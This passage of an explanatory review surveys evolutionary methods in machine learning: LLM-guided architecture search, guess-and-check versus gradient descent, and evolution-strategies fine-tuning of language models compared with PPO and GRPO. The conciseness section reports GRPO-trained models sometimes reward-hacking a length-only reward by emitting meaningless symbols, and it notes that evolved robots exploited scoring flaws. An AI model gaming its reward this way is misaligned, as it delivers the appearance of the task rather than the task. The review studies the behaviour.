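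Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses this kind of loop to evolve programs in general. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) applies AlphaEvolve to mathematics. A language model mutates the better programs, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. The evaluator can often measure exactly what the user wants in mathematics, whereas in architecture search it usually has to predict how a large model will perform from a small one.

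*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that searches for better forms of linear attention. Linear attention needs much less computation on long texts than the attention in an ordinary Transformer, because the computation grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than to its square. ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments and found 105 architectures that the paper describes as state of the art. The best of them outperformed DeltaNet, an existing design, by nearly three times the margin that Mamba2, another existing design, did.

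*ASI-Evolve* (2026) gives the same two figures, 1,773 rounds and 105 architectures better than DeltaNet, so it probably describes the same search rather than an independent replication. The system started with about 150 notes drawn from 100 research papers. It also checked that no architecture could use later words to predict earlier ones, because a network that did so could get an excellent score by copying the answer. The researchers chose five of the 105 to test at a larger scale, a sensible precaution because some architectures could have won by chance in 1,773 noisy experiments.

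A later search, reported in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), evaluated far fewer candidates (63) and selected one called Context-First DeltaNet. Earlier designs in this family store information about the text in a matrix, whose output depends on the query. The new design adds a vector that contributes the same context to every query. For each new word, the model updates the vector first, then updates the matrix using only what the vector did not predict.

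The researchers retrained this architecture and three existing ones at about 1.3 billion parameters, which is larger than in the search and the size of a small open language model. They report that this architecture remained effective. The teams that ran the searches also ran the larger-scale tests of both this design and the ASI-Arch designs. Zhao and colleagues' comparison doesn't provide an independent check, because they left out linear attention.

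Other systems differ in how much freedom they give the language model. *Large Language Model-Guided Evolutionary Discovery of Native Neural Architectures* (2026) evolves networks whose neurons communicate in pulses, keeping the overall model fixed and changing only the blocks inside it. *EvoTreeNAD* (2026) starts with no architecture, whereas the Evolved Transformer and Primer both needed the Transformer as a starting point. However, its language model was very likely trained on many descriptions of the Transformer, so the search probably doesn't start entirely from scratch.

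### Architectures under distribution shift

Retraining an architecture on new data is a different test from running an already trained network on data that differ from its training set. Most architecture searches compare candidates by their performance on validation images drawn at random from the same collection as the training images, so they don't select for architectures that, for example, work on drawings after being trained on photographs.

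*NAS-OoD* (2021) builds the shift into the search. One network, the generator, learns to produce altered images on which the current architectures do badly, while the search looks for an architecture that does well on them:

α* = argmin_α max_G L(α, G)

where α is the architecture, G is the generator and L is the loss on the images it produces. The idea resembles COvolve's, in which environments become harder as policies improve. The method achieved significantly higher accuracy on shifted images than earlier methods designed for the purpose, and did so with smaller networks. Gradient descent carried out both halves of this search, so the result supports selecting architectures on shifted data but is not evidence about evolution.

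*Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024), which covers the same work, concludes that architecture affects how well a network handles shifted data. It calls the evidence preliminary and says that how architecture has this effect is still an open problem.

*Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) provides a larger set of comparisons, a benchmark of 3,000 Transformers for images. The researchers drew the architectures at random from one family of designs and measured each one's accuracy on ordinary and shifted images. Comparing the two scores shows whether the architecture that is most accurate on ordinary images is also accurate on shifted ones.

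## Do selection and gradient descent find different solutions?

In most architecture searches, evolution proposed the structures and gradient descent trained the weights. Evolution can also set the weights. If a network trained this way reaches the same training score as one trained by gradient descent, the two may still behave differently in new conditions.

Some researchers hold that generalisation comes mainly from the architecture and the data. On this view, most weight settings that fit the training examples also do well on new ones, so it hardly matters how a search finds one. Others hold that the path a search takes shapes what the network learns, so two networks with identical scores could work very differently inside and would behave differently once conditions or goals changed.

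### Small mutations as noisy gradient descent

One reason to expect similar results is that some simple kinds of evolution follow the gradient without calculating it. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved this for a single network that changes by mutation. At each step, their algorithm adds a random number with standard deviation σ to every weight and measures the change in the loss U, the error that training is meant to reduce. It keeps the mutated network with probability

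min(1, exp(−β·ΔU))

and otherwise returns to the old one. A mutation that lowers the loss always survives. One that raises the loss may survive too, but the more harm it does, the lower its chances. β sets how strict the selection is.

Small mutations go uphill as often as downhill, so without selection they would cancel out on average. Selection removes some of the uphill ones, and more of those that climb steeply. This leaves an average movement per step of

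−(βσ²/2) · ∂U/∂w

for each weight w, which is gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2. Suppose that β is 1, σ is 0.1 and the loss has a slope of 2. Selection then moves the weight downhill by 0.01 per step on average, while random noise moves it by about 0.1. Noise partly cancels itself over time and the steady movement does not. After 400 steps on the same slope, the steady movement adds up to 4 and the noise typically to about 2.

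Under the strictest selection, which rejects every mutation that raises the loss, the network's weights still move down the gradient on average, but the size of the step no longer depends on how steep the slope is. Whitelam and colleagues also found in simulations that the match with gradient descent held for mutations of ordinary size, in both shallow and deep networks.

The proof covers one network with a fixed structure. Whitelam and colleagues note that more complicated methods, such as those that change a network's structure, do not reduce to simple gradient descent. The match with noise-free gradient descent also holds only for the average of many runs, so a single run can end up elsewhere. In a network with a million weights, a mutation moves the weights by a total distance of about 1,000σ. Under the strictest selection, a surviving mutation has moved only about 0.8σ down the gradient.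 Nearly all the rest is random movement among networks with similar losses. The network a run ends with may therefore depend on which kinds of network are most common among those that fit the data.

### Networks found by guessing

Researchers can find out which kinds of solution are common by guessing weights. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) defines this method, guess and check, as drawing weights at random from a fixed distribution and accepting them if the training loss falls below a threshold. This is selection without inheritance, since each guess is independent of the earlier ones.

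*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) compares random sampling with SGD (stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time). For each function f that a network might compute after fitting a training set S, it estimates two probabilities:

- P_B(f|S), the probability that a randomly drawn network computes f, given that it fits S
- P_SGD(f|S), the probability that a network trained by SGD until it fits S computes f

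The two were strongly correlated across several standard networks and datasets. A tiny fraction of the possible functions accounted for most of the probability under both, and these functions were simple and generalised well. The study concludes that SGD is not the main source of a network's bias towards simple functions, though it finds smaller differences that depend on the optimiser.

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) used guess and check on LeNet, a small image-recognition network with more than 10,000 weights. They drew every weight at random between −1 and 1, again and again, until a network classified all its training images correctly. The training sets had between two and 32 images from two classes, such as two handwritten digits. Larger sets would have taken too long, since a network that answered at random would get all 16 images right once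 in about 65,000 tries, and all 32 right once in about four billion.

LeNet can fit this few training images and still misclassify 10,000 test images, so good generalisation was not guaranteed. But the guessed networks did much better than simple linear models, and about as well as networks trained by SGD to the same loss. Chiang and colleagues explain this by the "volume hypothesis", the idea that, among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up much more of weight space than those that generalise badly.

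Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD would have done much better if they had not compared networks at equal loss. All the networks classified the training images perfectly, but the guessed ones mostly had higher losses because they separated the two classes less clearly. The researchers also tried larger training sets and more classes, using methods closer to evolution, which search near the best network so far instead of guessing afresh. The networks found this way generalised about as well as those trained with SGD, though the researchers note that this does not directly support the volume hypothesis.

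*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) found that the starting weights had put SGD at a disadvantage. Weights drawn between −1 and 1 produce very large outputs. Once such a network classifies the training images correctly, its loss is almost zero, so the gradients are tiny and SGD barely changes the weights. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks by each method on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% on test images and guess and check 82.8%. With the smaller starting weights that researchers normally use, SGD reached 96.3%. The change made no difference to guess and check, because scaling all the weights in a layer changes the size of LeNet's outputs but not which class it picks.

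Random answers would score about 50% on this task. Guess and check reached 83% without an optimiser, so the architecture accounts for much of the improvement over chance. But SGD cut the error rate from about 17% to 4%, so the optimiser matters too. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the training images, it improved almost all of them.

Changing the size of the networks also helped to separate the effect of SGD from that of the architecture. Wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD, but about equally well when found by guess and check, so the benefit of width came from SGD. Deeper networks generalised worse under guess and check, and the same or worse under SGD, which suggests that the architecture was responsible. Peleg and Hein do not conclude that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks do well with more data.

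Theory has not settled the question. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* studies matrix factorisation, a simplified model in which the "network" is a product of matrices. It proves that as the matrices get wider, guess and check generalises worse and becomes inferior to gradient descent. It also proves that guess and check generalises better with depth, the opposite of what Peleg and Hein measured in their image networks.

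Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, give a more favourable proof for guessing. They consider a network of width W and depth D that is drawn at random from all those that fit n training examples. If a smaller network, of width w and depth d, could also explain the data, then the large one's error is at most roughly

w·d·W·D / n

leaving out constants and logarithms. A small network fits inside a large one in an enormous number of ways, because the spare neurons can take many different values without changing the output much. These copies outnumber the large networks that fit the examples but generalise badly. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights but only doubles the bound. The result holds in a weaker form even if some training labels are wrong and the network has to fit them anyway.

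All these results are about new examples from the same source as the training examples, so they give little reason to expect selection and gradient descent to produce the same behaviour under distribution shift.

### Guessing near a trained network

Guess and check becomes much more powerful when it starts from a network that gradient descent has already trained. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to the weights of language models and measured how often this improved their scores. They call the result the solution density:

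δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

where θ is the trained weights, ε the noise, s the score on a task and m the required improvement. In models with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, the density rose steadily with size. In small models, useful changes were so rare that finding them took a structured search such as gradient descent.

Gan and Isola turned this into a training method. In a single generation, it makes thousands of noisy copies of a model, scores each on some training questions and keeps the best 50, whose answers to each new question are combined by vote. On models of up to 8 billion parameters, this mostly matched or beat evolution strategies, PPO and GRPO (a gradient-based RL algorithm common for language models) with the same training computation. However, producing 50 answers per question takes a lot of computation, and some of the competing methods were scored on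 a single answer. Part of the gain came from better formatting rather than better reasoning.

Gan and Isola conclude that the choice of search method hardly matters once a model has been pretrained well. This supports the view that different methods reach similar results, but only for the last stage of training, because gradient descent did the pretraining. Guessing the weights of a large language model from scratch would be hopeless.

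The copies that improved most on one task also tended to get worse at others, and this tendency was stronger in larger models. Selecting a copy by its score on one task can therefore produce a model that has lost abilities the score did not measure.

### Two networks that draw the same picture

Test scores cannot show whether two networks reach the same answers in the same way. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks small enough to inspect completely. The evolved ones came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture was generated by a CPPN, which set the colour of each pixel. HyperNEAT uses the same kind of network to set weights. A visitor saw 15 pictures at a time and picked one or more as parents of the next 15. A version of NEAT produced the offspring, so the networks started small and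 grew. Visitors could also continue from pictures that others had published, and one such line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

Kumar and colleagues then converted the evolved network into a conventional layered one that performed exactly the same calculation. They used gradient descent to train a second network with the same architecture, but random starting weights, to reproduce the skull. After 100,000 steps of training on every pixel of the image, its skull looked identical to the evolved network's.

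Each neuron in such a network has an output for every position, so its activity can be drawn as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in an early layer and persisted through the later ones, and different neurons corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the copy, symmetry appeared only in the final layer, and the pictures from earlier neurons were a disorderly patchwork.

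Kumar and colleagues call the copy's representation "fractured" and "entangled". It is fractured because the network encodes the same shape, half a skull, separately for each side. It is entangled because features that should be independent affect one another. The researchers call the opposite a unified, factored representation.

Suppose a network draws two eyes using x², which is the same at 0.3 and −0.3. A single weight can then set the size of both eyes. Another network could draw exactly the same eyes with separate neurons for each eye, but changing one of its weights might enlarge only one eye.

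The researchers looked for this difference with weight sweeps, in which they varied one weight while holding the others fixed and redrew the picture at each value. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth and another made it wink, and the result still looked like a skull. Sweeps of the copy's weights produced meaningless distortions. The same happened with a butterfly and an apple from Picbreeder, where one weight in the evolved apple network only swung the stem from side to side.

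Kumar and colleagues chose which sweeps to display, trying to show both networks at their best, and published all the others. They also checked whether the copy might be organised so that meaningful changes involve many weights at once. When they moved all the weights together in random directions, the evolved skull still changed in sensible ways and the copy still did not.

Both networks give the same output for every pixel, so this experiment did not test generalisation to new inputs. The sweeps measure something closer to what Parter and colleagues found in their circuits, where a history of changing goals made small mutations more useful. A well-organised network should be easier to adapt by further training or evolution. Kumar and colleagues argue that it should also generalise better where training data are sparse, because a network that has learnt a rule separately for each context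 may lack that rule in a new context.

Their evidence for this in language models is suggestive at best. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but failed all three times with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right. It may have learnt a single method of counting, or it may just have seen more examples.

It is also unclear how much of the difference between the skulls came from the training method. On Picbreeder, people chose the parents without a skull as the goal, and people tend to like symmetry. Symmetry appeared in the line of descent long before anything resembled a skull, and later networks inherited it. Gradient descent had a fixed target from the start and a network with far more connections than the evolved one. When Kumar and colleagues tried gradient descent on the original evolved structure, all three attempts got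 stuck.

An earlier experiment suggests that a fixed target affects how a network is organised more than the absence of gradients does. Woolley and Stanley reported in 2011 that when NEAT evolved networks to match Picbreeder images without human selection, the results had many more neurons and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues take this as a hint that these networks were fractured too, and expect evolutionary algorithms to produce fractured representations when they optimise for one fixed objective. Researchers have evolved most walkers and pole balancers for a fixed objective, so the Picbreeder skull gives little reason to think that their networks are better organised than ones trained by gradient descent.

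### Learning a series of tasks

If inherited symmetry explains the skull, the order in which a network learns things should matter in other tasks too. Nisioti and colleagues tested this in 2025 by giving evolution and reinforcement learning the same series of increasingly difficult tasks.

Two of the series used logic problems. In the parity task, the network had to output whether the number of 1s among its inputs was odd. It began with two bits and got another each time it solved a level, up to six. A network that has mastered two bits but ignores the third is right only when the third is 0, which is half the time, so it starts the new level no better than guessing. In the other series, the network had to learn a simplified version of a processor's arithmetic logic unit (ALU), which performs whichever operation its control inputs select. That series had nine levels, and at each one the network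 had to perform the new operation and all the earlier ones.

In a third series, a robot had to pass seven markers in a maze in the right order. Its sensors detected the walls but not the markers. The simple version of the robot was a sphere that could move in any direction on the floor. The results over ten runs of each method were:

| Method | Parity | ALU | Markers reached by the simple robot |
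|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | All levels | All levels | About 3 of 7 |
| NEAT | All levels | Stopped at level 5 | About 5 of 7 |
| HyperNEAT | Early progress only | Early progress only | About 3 of 7 |
| PPO | First level only | First level only | 1 of 7 |

Nisioti and colleagues found that PPO solved six-bit parity perfectly when trained on it from the start, but did worse when it learned the easier levels first. NEAT, by contrast, did slightly worse without the easier levels. This is good evidence that earlier training affects the result, because the final task stayed the same and only the training before it changed.

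The researchers attribute PPO's failure to a known weakness of reinforcement learning when the task changes during training, but did not test this explanation. The methods also received different information, since evolution scored each network on every combination of inputs, while PPO learnt from one randomly chosen combination at a time. Telling PPO which marker to aim for did not help it in the maze.

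MAP-Elites did as badly as PPO in the maze, but for a different reason. Its collection of controllers covered the whole maze, and some reached the end, but they earned little reward because they had not passed the markers in order. Variety helped the search reach new places but did not help it build one skill on another. In a version without markers, the same exploration found the best solution.

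NEAT's advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the sphere with Ant, a more complex four-legged robot. The maze and markers were the same, but the robot also had to learn to walk, and NEAT reached only the first marker. None of the methods they tested could handle both complex movement and transfer between tasks.

Results were mixed on a task in which a running robot, HalfCheetah, had to cross obstacles of three increasing heights. NEAT earned the highest reward. PPO ran faster but often flipped the robot over, apparently because it had learnt to ignore the obstacles. When every obstacle was set to the middle height, PPO did as well as before and NEAT did worse. When every obstacle was set to the greatest height, PPO got stuck at the first one, while NEAT got past them mainly by flipping over.

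HyperNEAT transferred poorly, but in a simple maze where heading straight for the target led into a wall, it found the way round and PPO did not. It failed in a larger maze with several traps, and also when it had to control Ant.

Nisioti and colleagues left out the RL methods designed for changing tasks, and they tuned most of the algorithms only lightly. Their experiments therefore show that some evolutionary methods handle a series of tasks better than standard PPO, not that evolution in general beats reinforcement learning. The experiments also measure success during continued training, so they do not show how well a finished network would perform on a task it had not been trained on.

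### Collections of policies

In *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery*, Chalumeau, Boige and colleagues (2022) tested finished networks. They compared four quality diversity methods, including MAP-Elites, with four reinforcement learning (RL) methods that also produce a set of different policies. The RL methods give a policy extra reward if an observer could tell from its behaviour which policy is running.

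One of the evolutionary methods, PGA-MAP-Elites, is a hybrid. It keeps the grid and selection rule of MAP-Elites, but some of its mutations move the weights along a gradient estimated by reinforcement learning. Every method trained for two hours on the same graphics processor, and the researchers repeated each experiment five times. The highest scores on unchanged robots were:

| Robot | MAP-Elites | PGA-MAP-Elites | Best RL method |
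|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 425 | 1,450 | 1,710 |
| Walker | 687 | 1,220 | 1,190 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,230 | 1,750 | 2,130 |

Evolution with random mutation alone did far worse than the other methods on these robots. With gradient-based mutations, evolution performed almost as well as reinforcement learning and narrowly beat it on Walker.

The researchers then changed the strength of gravity or the motors of one leg. Without further training, they tested every policy each method had produced and used the best one. For changes of less than 50%, the hybrids did about as well as the RL methods, while purely mutation-based evolution did worse. For larger changes, evolution had the advantage. A quality diversity method came first in 10 of the 12 most extreme conditions. With gravity at a quarter of its normal strength, PGA-MAP-Elites lost no more than 40% of its performance, while the RL methods lost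 at least 60%.

The damaged six-legged robot also recovered by choosing from a large stock of behaviours. The size of the collection may explain much of the advantage here, since the evolutionary methods could store up to 1,024 policies, while the RL methods became unstable if they had to learn that many. So the result does not show that an individual evolved policy is more robust than one trained by RL.

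In a harder test, HalfCheetah had to jump over hurdles that were absent during training. A second network, trained with PPO, chose which stored policy to run for the next ten steps. It learnt to clear several hurdles in a row with policies from PGA-MAP-Elites, and did about equally well with those from one of the RL methods. It failed with the policies from all the other methods, both evolutionary and RL.

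## Language models fine-tuned by evolution strategies, 2025 and 2026

Gan and Isola improved trained language models with a single generation of random guesses. Evolution strategies (ES) can start from the same kind of model but take hundreds of small steps, each with a new set of noisy copies of the model. This is a form of fine-tuning, further training that adapts a pretrained model to a particular task or style. Developers who fine-tune a model from rewards usually use PPO or GRPO.

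*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to use evolution strategies (ES) on all the weights of models with billions of parameters. Earlier ES experiments had used 10,000 or more copies of the network per step, on networks with at most a few million weights, and researchers generally assumed that ES could not train much larger ones. Qiu and colleagues used 30 copies per step.

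### One step of ES on a language model

At each step, the algorithm makes N noisy copies of the model and has each one answer the same training questions. Copy i earns an average reward Rᵢ, and the weights θ then move as follows:

θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ zᵢεᵢ, with zᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / s

Here εᵢ is the noise in copy i, and R̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of all the copies' rewards. This is the 2017 update, except that the rewards are standardised and the step size α absorbs the division by the noise scale σ.

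Standardising puts rewards from every task and training stage on the same scale. For three copies of the model, rewards of 0.30, 0.32 and 0.34 become z-scores of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, as do rewards of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found that training rewards were lower without standardising. The drawback is that the model never settles, because even when the copies' rewards differ only by chance, standardising scales those differences up to the usual size and the model takes a step of the usual length in a random direction.

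Memory is the other practical obstacle, since 30 copies of a model with billions of weights would not fit on most machines. Qiu and colleagues rebuild the noise from random seeds, as researchers had done in 2017. They add noise to the model one layer at a time, score the model, and then subtract the same noise to restore the original. A machine therefore needs memory for only one model and one extra layer. Backpropagation would also need memory for gradients and the intermediate results of each calculation.

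GRPO explores by sampling several answers to each question from a single model. It compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and backpropagation then makes the tokens (words or parts of words) in the better answers more likely. GRPO samples every token at random, whereas ES draws random noise for the weights once per copy of the model. In Qiu and colleagues' version of ES, each copy always picks its most probable next token, so any difference in reward comes from the weights.

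### EGGROLL and low-rank noise

Larger populations are slow because every copy needs its own noise for every weight. A single table of 4,096 × 4,096 weights takes 16.8 million random numbers per copy. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced a cheaper method called EGGROLL, which builds the noise for each table from two thin tables, A and B:

E = ABᵀ / √r

where r, the rank, is the number of columns in A and B. With r = 1, the same noise takes only 8,192 random numbers. The computer never has to write out E, because for any input x

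(W + σE)x = Wx + (σ/√r) · A(Bᵀx)

All the copies share the weights W, and each adds a small correction of its own.

Rank-one noise is very restricted, because every row of E is a multiple of the same row. But the update adds up the noise from many copies, so it can change the weights in ways no single copy did. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that if the reward changes roughly linearly over the range of the noise, rank-one noise in a table of this size raises the variance of the gradient estimate by only 0.098%. They also constructed a case in which rank-one noise pushes the search away from an optimum, though this cannot happen if the reward is a quadratic function of the weights.

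Their own variant, LOO-ROLL, scores each direction once instead of in a mirrored pair. With the same training time, it beat EGGROLL by 3 to 14 percentage points on two sets of maths problems in models of 1.7, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

### Why 30 copies can be enough

*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) derives a formula for the share of an evolution strategies step that follows the gradient. With 30 randomly perturbed copies of a model with 4 billion weights, that share is less than a hundred-millionth of the step's squared length, even in the best case, and the rest is random. This is because 30 random directions cover almost none of a space with billions of dimensions.

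In *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain how such steps can still work. As Gan and Isola summarise it, the reward curves noticeably in only a small number of directions and is nearly flat in the others, so random movement along the flat directions barely changes the reward. Suppose a step moves the model by a random amount s in every direction, and this lowers the reward by ½hs² for each curved direction, where h is the curvature. If only 1,000 of 4 billion directions are curved, the random movement lowers the reward by 4 million times less than if all of them were. The small useful part of each step can then accumulate without the random movement undoing it.

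Gan and Isola also cite a 2026 study in which a model learnt mathematical reasoning tasks by updating just 13 parameters. This fits the idea that fine-tuning needs to change the weights in only a few directions, at least for tasks that the pretrained model can nearly do already.

The need for a population of about 30 also depends on the reward. Cho and Han, in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, point out that a population of one can be enough when the reward measures how much probability the model gives to the correct text. Training with right-or-wrong rewards often needs a population of about 30. If two copies of the model get the same number of answers right, comparing them provides no information. Cho and Han attribute most of the gap to the design and normalisation of the reward.

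Ba and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer copies. They trained three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. After 300 steps, using 16 copies instead of 64 lowered the training reward by 0.035 in the model with 0.5 billion parameters, but by only 0.005 at 1.5 billion and 0.003 at 3 billion. The larger models reached rewards of about 0.84 and 0.90, compared with 0.53 for the smallest, so there was less room for a difference to appear.

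### Countdown scores against PPO and GRPO

Qiu and colleagues' main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine a few given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. These are the percentages of puzzles solved:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | PPO | Best GRPO version | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
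| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Evolution strategies (ES) did best on all seven models with the same settings throughout, whereas Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement learning (RL) algorithms separately for each model. But the RL scores depended heavily on the code. The Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters reached at most 14.8% with one implementation of GRPO, but 27.8% with another. A better implementation might have closed more of the gap with ES.

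On five sets of maths problems, evolution strategies (ES) roughly matched published models that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning (RL). ES also raised a model's Sudoku score from 2.5% to 69.5%, though Qiu and colleagues did not report RL results for Sudoku.

### Rewarding short answers

Qiu and colleagues then trained Qwen-2.5-7B to answer questions more briefly. The reward depended only on length, so short nonsense could score as well as a short correct answer. GRPO can discourage drift into nonsense by penalising the KL divergence between the new model and the original, with strength β. ES had no such penalty.

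| Method | β | Average reward | KL divergence from original | Reward hacking in some runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 | 0.86 | Yes |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.35 | Yes |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.59 | No |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.38 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | none | 0.889 | 0.27 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | none | 0.919 | 0.81 | No |

With little or no penalty, GRPO sometimes produced a few meaningless symbols instead of words, and the averages leave out those runs. ES never produced such symbols, and it earned similar rewards while changing the model's output less.

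Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons. GRPO samples tokens, so it can by chance produce a symbol that earns a high reward and then reinforce it. ES maximises the average reward of many networks with similar weights, so a trick that stops working when the weights change slightly adds little to that average.

The second reason applies only to fragile tricks, because a trick that most of the noisy copies can perform would also raise the average. Many evolved robots and simulated creatures exploited flaws in their scoring. The experiment covered one model and one reward, with four runs per setting. It is good evidence that ES can avoid a hack that GRPO learns, but it is too narrow to show that ES resists hacks in general. Qiu and colleagues also expect ES to preserve a model's ethical guardrails better, but the conciseness test did not measure this.

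### Losing earlier abilities

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ES makes a model lose abilities it already had. The experiments used Qiu and colleagues' ES code, two small models and 200 training examples per task.

Evolution strategies and GRPO were first compared on accuracy, using Countdown and three sets of maths problems. GRPO was more accurate in seven of the eight comparisons, by 0.3 to 4.1 points in six of those and by 22 points on Countdown with Llama-3.2-1B.

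This contradicts Qiu and colleagues' ranking. Model size and the amount of data can't explain the disagreement, since the two studies trained some of the same models on the same number of examples. For Llama-3.2-1B on Countdown, their ES scores were close (16.8% and 15.2%), but GRPO reached at most 14.9% in one study and 37.6% in the other, probably because of differences in the GRPO code or its settings. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the ES scores also differed (37.3% and 53.0%), so the studies probably also evaluated the models differently or trained them for different lengths of time.

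Abdi and colleagues then measured whether the Qwen model kept an earlier ability while it trained on Countdown. They tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text. Under ES, the Countdown score was close to its peak after about 200 steps and barely rose after that, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. Under GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable.

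Hoy and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3-4B, on four tasks, again with 200 examples each. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. When they trained the model separately on each task, the accuracies were:

| Task | Before | GRPO | ES, 100 steps | ES, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Maths | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
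| BoolQ | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

Hoy and colleagues also trained one model on the four tasks in sequence. With 300 ES steps per task, the model clearly got worse at earlier tasks as it learnt new ones, so they used 100 steps per task for the rest of the study. They then measured two untrained abilities. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the score fell steadily from 77.5% to 73.8% under ES but rose by 0.8 points under GRPO. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. They had switched off GRPO's KL penalty, so the penalty can't have protected its MMLU score.

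ES also did better at forward transfer, where training on one task improves performance on another that the model has not yet trained on. Over three runs, chemistry accuracy rose from 64% to 69% after ES training on Countdown and maths alone, but fell by about a point under GRPO. Maths accuracy rose by three or four points after ES training on Countdown, but there was no such gain on BoolQ. As in Gan and Isola's experiments, some of the improvement may come from better formatting.

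### The random-walk account

After the first task, ES had moved the weights 87 times as far as GRPO had. Hoy and colleagues attribute this to how the weights move in directions that do not affect the reward.

In such a direction, a copy's z-score is unrelated to its noise. The step for each weight is then α times the average of N random numbers with a variance of 1, so it has a variance of α²/N. Over T independent steps the variances add up to α²T/N, and over d weights the expected squared distance is

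‖θ_T − θ₀‖² = α²Td / N

With α = 0.00075, T = 100, d = 4 billion and N = 30, this gives 7,500, whose square root is 86.6. The measured distance was 87.3. The formula also fits the later tasks:

| After training on | Total ES steps | Predicted distance | Measured, ES | Measured, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 100 | 86.6 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
| Maths | 200 | 122.5 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| Chemistry | 300 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
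| BoolQ | 400 | 173.2 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

The prediction uses no information about the tasks, so almost all the movement must be a random walk. GRPO follows the gradient, which is near zero along flat directions, so it stays close to the original model.

A distance of 87 spread over 4 billion weights is only about 0.0014 per weight. The noise added to each copy is 0.0015 per weight, so after 100 steps the model has moved about as far from its starting point as a single noisy copy is from the current model. ES repeatedly tests performance at that distance, but only on the current task. Moving the weights in a direction that doesn't affect Countdown performance may still affect MMLU performance.

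Hoy and colleagues checked this by moving the original model's weights in various directions. MMLU and IFEval scores fell similarly along the ES direction and random directions. The GRPO direction lowered the scores more per unit of distance, but GRPO moves the weights a much shorter distance.

The two methods end up in the same region of weight space, even though they move the weights in almost perpendicular directions. Hoy and colleagues blended the final ES and GRPO weights in several proportions, and the blends scored about as high as the weighted average of the two models' scores, or higher. Selection and gradient descent therefore reached compatible solutions on the trained tasks, and most of the difference between them lay in directions that scores on those tasks did not reflect.

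This account also explains conflicting results on KL divergence. Qiu and colleagues found that ES changed a model's output less than GRPO did on the task it was trained on. Hoy and colleagues also found slightly less change under ES on Countdown after training on it. But across their whole sequence of tasks, the ratio of the average change on the other tasks to the change on the trained task was more than twice as large under ES as under GRPO, though this ratio varied a lot between runs.

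### Population size and anchoring

If the random walk causes forgetting, a larger population should reduce it. Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*, tested this by training Qwen-2.5-3B on Countdown and measuring six other abilities. (Several of them had also worked on *Evolution Strategies at Scale*.)

They also tried a remedy called anchored weight decay, which pulls the weights back towards their original values θ₀ after each step. In one version the pull is proportional to the distance:

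θ ← θ − αλ(θ − θ₀)

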